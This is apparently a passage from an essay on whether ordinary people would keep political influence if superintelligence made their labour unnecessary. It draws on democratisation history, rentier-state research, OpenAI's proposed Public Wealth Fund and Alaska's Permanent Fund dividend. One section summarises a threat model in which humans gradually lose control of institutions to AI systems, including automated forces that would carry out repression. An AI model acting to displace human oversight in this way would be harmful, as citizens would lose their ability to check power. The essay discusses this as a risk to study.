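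Governments faced a similar choice over nuclear weapons. In 1981 the political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that if the weapons spread slowly to more countries, war would become less likely because each country would fear retaliation. Most governments preferred the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which five countries kept their weapons and nearly all the others promised not to build any. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that they keep the promise.

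Inspectors can look for nuclear weapons programmes partly because enriching uranium takes large, specialised plants. Large data centres are also hard to hide, but the computing power that a given AI system needs keeps falling. Forethought estimates that it falls tenfold a year. At that rate, a system that needs a gigawatt of electricity today would need a megawatt in three years, about as much as a large office building. It would then be much easier to give everyone a superintelligence, but inspectors would have much more trouble finding the dangerous ones.

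## Would people keep a political voice if their work were no longer needed?

Most plans for sharing power over superintelligence ultimately rely on governments. Zuckerberg expects democracies to restrain companies like his, and the inspectors Altman prefers would work for an international body set up by states. Such plans protect ordinary people only if governments have to listen to the public. One explanation for why governments listen is that they have needed huge numbers of people to work, pay taxes and fight. On this view, factories and railways gave more people a say in politics largely because they increased that need. A superintelligence that could do the work, bring in the revenue and run the army would remove the need.

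### Why rulers gave people the vote

Britain's Reform Act of 1832 enlarged the electorate from about 500,000 men to about 800,000. The prime minister, Earl Grey, said he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution", a remark quoted in von Knebel's *Tearing at the Seams?* (2026), a review of theories about the rise of democracy.

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson explained such reforms in a 2000 paper as a way for a frightened elite to make a promise of better treatment believable. The vote is harder to take back than a concession such as cheaper bread, which people know the elite could withdraw once the crowds went home. Elites therefore share power when revolt is a serious threat and repression would be worse for them than the taxes that new voters are likely to demand.

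Events before 1832 provide some direct evidence for this. In 1830 farm labourers across southern England smashed threshing machines and burned haystacks in the Swing riots. The economists Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found in 2015 that constituencies near the riots later elected more supporters of reform. Von Knebel doubts that fear of revolt was the main cause of democracy, because countries where many citizens own guns aren't noticeably more democratic. But gun ownership is a poor measure of the threat, since a general strike can frighten a government without guns.

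War gave rulers another reason to make concessions. In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), the political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage compared twenty countries over two centuries and found that governments imposed heavy taxes on the rich mainly when they had called up mass armies. Extending the vote had much less effect by itself. The top American income tax rate rose from 7% in 1915 to 77% in 1918. Campaigners had argued that if the state drafted poor men to fight, it should also tax the rich more heavily.

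Other historians and economists put more weight on party competition and on ideas. In 1867 Benjamin Disraeli's Conservatives passed a wider reform than the Liberals had proposed, partly in the hope that the new voters would be grateful. New Zealand's women won the vote in 1893 without a war or a revolutionary threat, after some 32,000 of them had signed petitions. The causes are hard to separate, because Disraeli's reform also came a year after a crowd tore down the railings of Hyde Park. But if party competition and ideas were major reasons people gained the vote, automation would not necessarily take it away.

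Being needed also does not guarantee the vote. Southern states took the vote from most Black men around 1900 while planters still relied on their labour. Being needed gives workers a political say only if they can strike without facing overwhelming force.

### Garfinkel's bet against democracy

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, asked in *Is Democracy a Fad?* (2021) whether the conditions that favoured democracy will last. States have existed for about 5,000 years, and democracy has been common for about 200 of them. He follows Acemoglu and Robinson in thinking that industry made elites less afraid of voters. Peasants could demand that a government divide up a large estate, but a car factory is hard to divide and its owner can threaten to build the next one abroad. Industry also made it riskier to deny people the vote, because workers lived close together in cities and could halt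 long supply chains.

Automation could reverse both effects. Suppose that an elite owns wealth worth 100. Crushing a protest movement would cost it 20, mostly in lost production, while voters would take 15 in taxes, so it is cheaper to let people vote. Then machines take over the work and the policing. Protesters can no longer stop production, so repression costs only 2, while voters who have no wages would demand 40. The elite now saves 38 by refusing. (The figures are invented, but the direction of each change is Garfinkel's.)

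Garfinkel describes the present as a period between industrialisation and full automation when conditions are unusually good for democracy. He would bet against democracy surviving the next several centuries, though he warns against trusting any theory of democracy too much. His appeal to the long historical record is the weaker part of his case. As one reader replied, some trends reverse after two centuries while others continue for much longer, and nobody has counted how many do each.

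### Losing influence a little at a time

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control of their societies without a coup or a rebellion by AI. People influence large institutions deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the institutions can't run without them. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this second kind of influence matters more, and that we overlook it because we have never seen a society without it.

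They begin with the economy. About 60% of American national income pays for work, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, so businesses mostly produce what working people want. If AI does the work, households lose their main income and businesses have less reason to serve them. A firm that insists on human managers loses customers to firms where AI makes decisions faster. People also stop training for careers that they expect AI to take, which makes firms depend on AI even more.

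In the milder version of this future, people are richer than today but control a shrinking share of an economy that mostly builds and runs AI systems. In the harsher version, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy until some can't afford necessities.

A belief that ruined the people who held it has usually died out with their community, which limited the harm it could do. AI systems can write propaganda, pass it on and learn from one another's output, so a harmful ideology could keep spreading even while it destroyed the communities that took it up. Human culture might still flourish at the margins of society. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever but little influence on the countries around them.

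The state depends on people to pay taxes and to serve as officials and soldiers, and soldiers can disobey. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power, but commandos refused to storm the Russian parliament building. An automated force would follow such an order, or at least wouldn't refuse out of sympathy with the crowd. Elections could continue, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass and how to interpret existing ones, and voters would struggle to tell who had made a decision.

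Each loss then makes the others harder to reverse. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and advertising to win favorable laws and public attitudes. A government can tax those companies and support the people who lost their jobs, but those people then depend for their income on a government that no longer depends on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues point out that this economic remedy requires trusting the state more just when it has less reason to earn that trust.

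The paper describes what could happen but doesn't estimate how likely any of it is or how fast it would be. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI alongside a gradual loss of human influence. But a slow decline gives people time to object while they still have votes. Voters have stopped profitable technologies before. Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023, during an energy crisis, after decades of public opposition. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that a country which gives up AI loses far more, including military strength, and that companies will look for ways round any limit that costs them a lot. Agreement between countries is therefore very important, and the researchers admit that nobody has a plausible plan for stopping the whole process.

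### Is income from AI like income from oil?

Some governments already receive much of their money without taxing people's work. Political scientists call them rentier states, and their income usually comes from oil. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2017), oil is the easiest industry to tax, and its high initial costs favour state ownership.

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that AI will put most governments in a similar position. They think powerful organisations look after ordinary people because those people bring in money and can threaten the organisations' power. A government funded by taxes on workers gains from providing schools and fair courts, because educated people with secure property earn more, but one funded by AI companies' profits gains more from building power stations for data centres.

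They expect this curse to be worse than oil's. Oil runs out, which gives its owners a reason to develop other industries, while AI keeps improving. Oil states also still need people. When opponents of Venezuela's president Hugo Chávez joined a strike at the state oil company in December 2002, production collapsed and he came close to losing power. He fired about 18,000 of the company's workers, regained control of the oil money and stayed in office until his death in 2013. A strike like this could not threaten a president whose revenue came from automated data centres.

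Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia, and mining supplies about a third in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. They write that the curse is taking hold when other countries' accounts start to look like those of these three countries. But the share alone is a poor guide to whether a government will answer to its people. Norway and Congo get almost the same share from resources, yet Norway is one of the world's most democratic countries and Congo has suffered decades of war and authoritarian rule.

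Norway had a long-established democracy and an honest civil service before it found its large oil fields in 1969. It also kept taxing its people heavily, so its government still depends on their work. A reader commenting on an online version of *The Intelligence Curse* objected that Norway and Congo differ in too many ways to show that good institutions explain their different outcomes. The objection is fair, and it applies equally to the claim that Congo's minerals are to blame for its politics.

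Larger comparisons haven't settled the matter either. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross studied 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil were less democratic. Ten years later, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over much longer periods, some from 1800, and found that they didn't generally become less democratic as their oil income grew. They suspected that some countries had come to rely on oil because their governments were already weak. Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied in 2014 that oil began to harm democracy only after the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil from foreign companies and could keep most of the profit.

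If Ross and Andersen are right, what matters is who receives the money. Private companies own most of the large AI systems today, so the profits would reach them before any government. Citizens might then have to worry both about governments that can ignore voters and about companies that can buy political influence.

The phrase "resource curse" also refers to a separate claim that natural resources slow economic growth. *Is the US Falling Victim to the Resource Curse* (Frankel, 2026) disputes the idea that more oil and gas must crowd out manufacturing, and *Benefiting the Resource Rich* (Havro and Santiso, 2011) presents Norway and Chile as countries that turned resources into growth. Both papers may be right even if oil weakens democracy.

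Omanis' living standards rose greatly, though they gained very little political say. Drago and Laine quote research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog that compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries received a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had a single autocrat throughout. Oman's child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while Equatorial Guinea's infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog explain such differences by what rulers feared. Oman's sultan came to power in 1970 during a rebellion, and schools and clinics helped him win people over. If AI made rebellion hopeless, a ruler would no longer have that reason to provide them.

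### Pensioners, soldiers and the vote

Retired people are the best evidence that people can keep a political voice when their labour isn't needed. In the 2024 American presidential election, about three quarters of citizens aged 65 and over voted, compared with under half of those aged 18 to 24. Governments also treat pensioners better than many people who work. American politicians of both parties promise not to cut Social Security, the public pension. Since 2011 Britain has raised its state pension almost every year by the highest of price growth, wage growth and 2.5%, though it left out wage growth in 2022.

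But pensioners live among workers who pay for their pensions and expect to receive one later, and most pensioners paid in for decades themselves. Pensioners also rely on a government that can afford its promises. Greek pensioners could vote, but Greek governments repeatedly cut pensions after 2010 because foreign creditors demanded it. In a society where almost everyone lived like a pensioner, the owners of AI could have power like that of Greece's creditors.

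Rights can also outlast the need that produced them. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, partly because it was drafting 18-year-olds to fight in Vietnam. It stopped drafting them two years later, and they still have the vote. Garfinkel's model, in which an elite decides whether to grant the vote, doesn't quite fit a country where people already have it. Somebody would have to get past courts, newspapers and rival parties to take it away.

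People may keep their political rights and still get less from government. The top American income tax rate has fallen from 70% in 1980 to 37%. Scheve and Stasavage think one reason is the end of mass armies, after which campaigners could no longer argue that the rich should pay higher taxes as their share of the sacrifice while others fought. Globalisation and changing beliefs about growth probably mattered too.

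Von Knebel treats why democracies survive as a separate question from why they arise. He cites research that found democratisation was followed by a rise of about 20% in income per person, which would give even selfish leaders a reason to keep it. But he expects AI to weaken some of democracy's advantages, since autocrats have tended to suffer from poor information and AI could give them better information. He also cites a finding that about four-fifths of democracies that start to become more autocratic end up breaking down. Nearly all of this evidence comes from countries that still needed their workers, so we can't use it to judge how much democracy's survival depends on that need.

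### OpenAI's offer of a public fund

Public ownership might replace wages as a source of income. Discussing the balance between labour and capital in March 2026, Altman worried that people may find it "hard in many of our current jobs to outwork a GPU". He predicted a painful few years with "very intense and uncomfortable debates", according to Lichtenberg.

OpenAI published its ideas on 6 April. Its announcement, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), calls them "intentionally early and exploratory" and offers research grants of up to $100,000. By June the company had received more than 400 responses.

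OpenAI's main proposal is a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI companies and firms that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to every citizen. OpenAI also wants higher taxes on the investment gains of the rich and possibly on automated labour, according to The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay*. Employers would test a four-day week at full pay, workers would get a formal role in deciding how their employers use AI, and extra unemployment support would start automatically when job losses passed a set level. OpenAI admits in the paper that the gains could end up with a few firms "like OpenAI".

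Some of OpenAI's proposals concern people's political voice. It wants rules for how governments use AI, better public access to records of what officials do with it, and safeguards to stop a faction inside a company from secretly using AI to gain power. These measures address some of Kulveit and colleagues' concerns that a fund alone can't.

OpenAI doesn't specify who would pay for the fund. Altman has separately suggested that large companies hand over shares worth 2.5% of their market value each year, as reported by Gardels, in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, a sympathetic article. If the fund kept every share, private investors would own this fraction of a company after t years:

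0.975^t

That leaves them with 78% after ten years and just under half after 28. If the companies were worth $60 trillion in total, the first year's shares would come to about $4,400 for each American. Such a fund would make ownership far more equal than it is now, but it would also give whoever controlled it a majority of the votes in nearly every large company. That could concentrate power in the government. The law could prevent this by letting citizens vote their own portions of the shares.

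Several critics liked the ideas in OpenAI's paper more than they trusted the company. Lucia Velasco of the Inter-American Development Bank told Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, that OpenAI was right that governments were behind, but that it had the most at stake. Soribel Feliz, a former Senate adviser, said she had heard most of the proposals in 2023 and that they still lacked real mechanisms. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment called the paper cover for "regulatory nihilism", arguing that changes this large won't happen unless somebody fights for them. He suggested that the AI industry spend its lobbying money on these changes. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, thought the paper was better than OpenAI's earlier ones, but noted that a political group funded partly by OpenAI's president had attacked a politician who backs similar rules.

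Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, objects that the fund would tie social programmes to the AI industry's success. A family whose dividend depended on AI profits might hesitate to vote for a safety rule that reduced those profits. OpenAI could answer that pension funds already own shares in companies that governments regulate, but few families depend on those shares for their whole income.

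### Alaska's dividend

Alaska has tested part of this idea for almost fifty years. In 1976 its voters amended the state constitution to save at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties in a Permanent Fund. By 2025 the fund held more than $80 billion, or roughly $110,000 for each of about 740,000 residents. The constitution protects the money saved, but a simple majority of the legislature can spend the earnings.

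Jay Hammond, the governor who championed the dividend, hoped a yearly payment would make residents defend the fund against politicians. For a long time this worked. In a 1999 advisory vote, 83% of voters rejected a plan to spend some of the fund's earnings on government services. The state had abolished its income tax in 1980, so residents received money from their government while paying it very little directly.

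Then oil prices fell, and in 2016 Governor Bill Walker cut the payment from about $2,050 to $1,022. After the courts upheld the cut, the legislature began choosing the amount each year instead of following the old formula. The dividend reached $3,284 in 2022, when oil was expensive and an election was near, and fell to $1,000 in 2025. The first payment, in 1982, was also $1,000, but it bought more than three times as much.

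Alaska's Permanent Fund could have paid residents a larger dividend. State law lets the legislature withdraw about 5% of the fund's value each year. With the fund at $80 billion, that is $4 billion, or $5,400 per resident. Most of the withdrawal now pays for schools, roads and other services. In 2018, Alaskans elected a governor, Mike Dunleavy, who had promised to restore the full dividend. When he cut more than $400 million from services the following year, other residents started a campaign to remove him. He stayed in office, but the legislature didn't restore the full dividend.

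Alaskans therefore kept their political voice and used it to argue with one another over the money. The outcome favoured high earners. Cutting the dividend by $1,000 takes $4,000 from a family of four, which is a tenth of a $40,000 income but a hundredth of a $400,000 income. Walker had also proposed bringing back an income tax, which would have taken more from the richer family, but the legislature didn't pass it. The poorer family could at least look for more work to make up the loss, but if superintelligence had taken over most paid work, the family's only recourse would be to vote.
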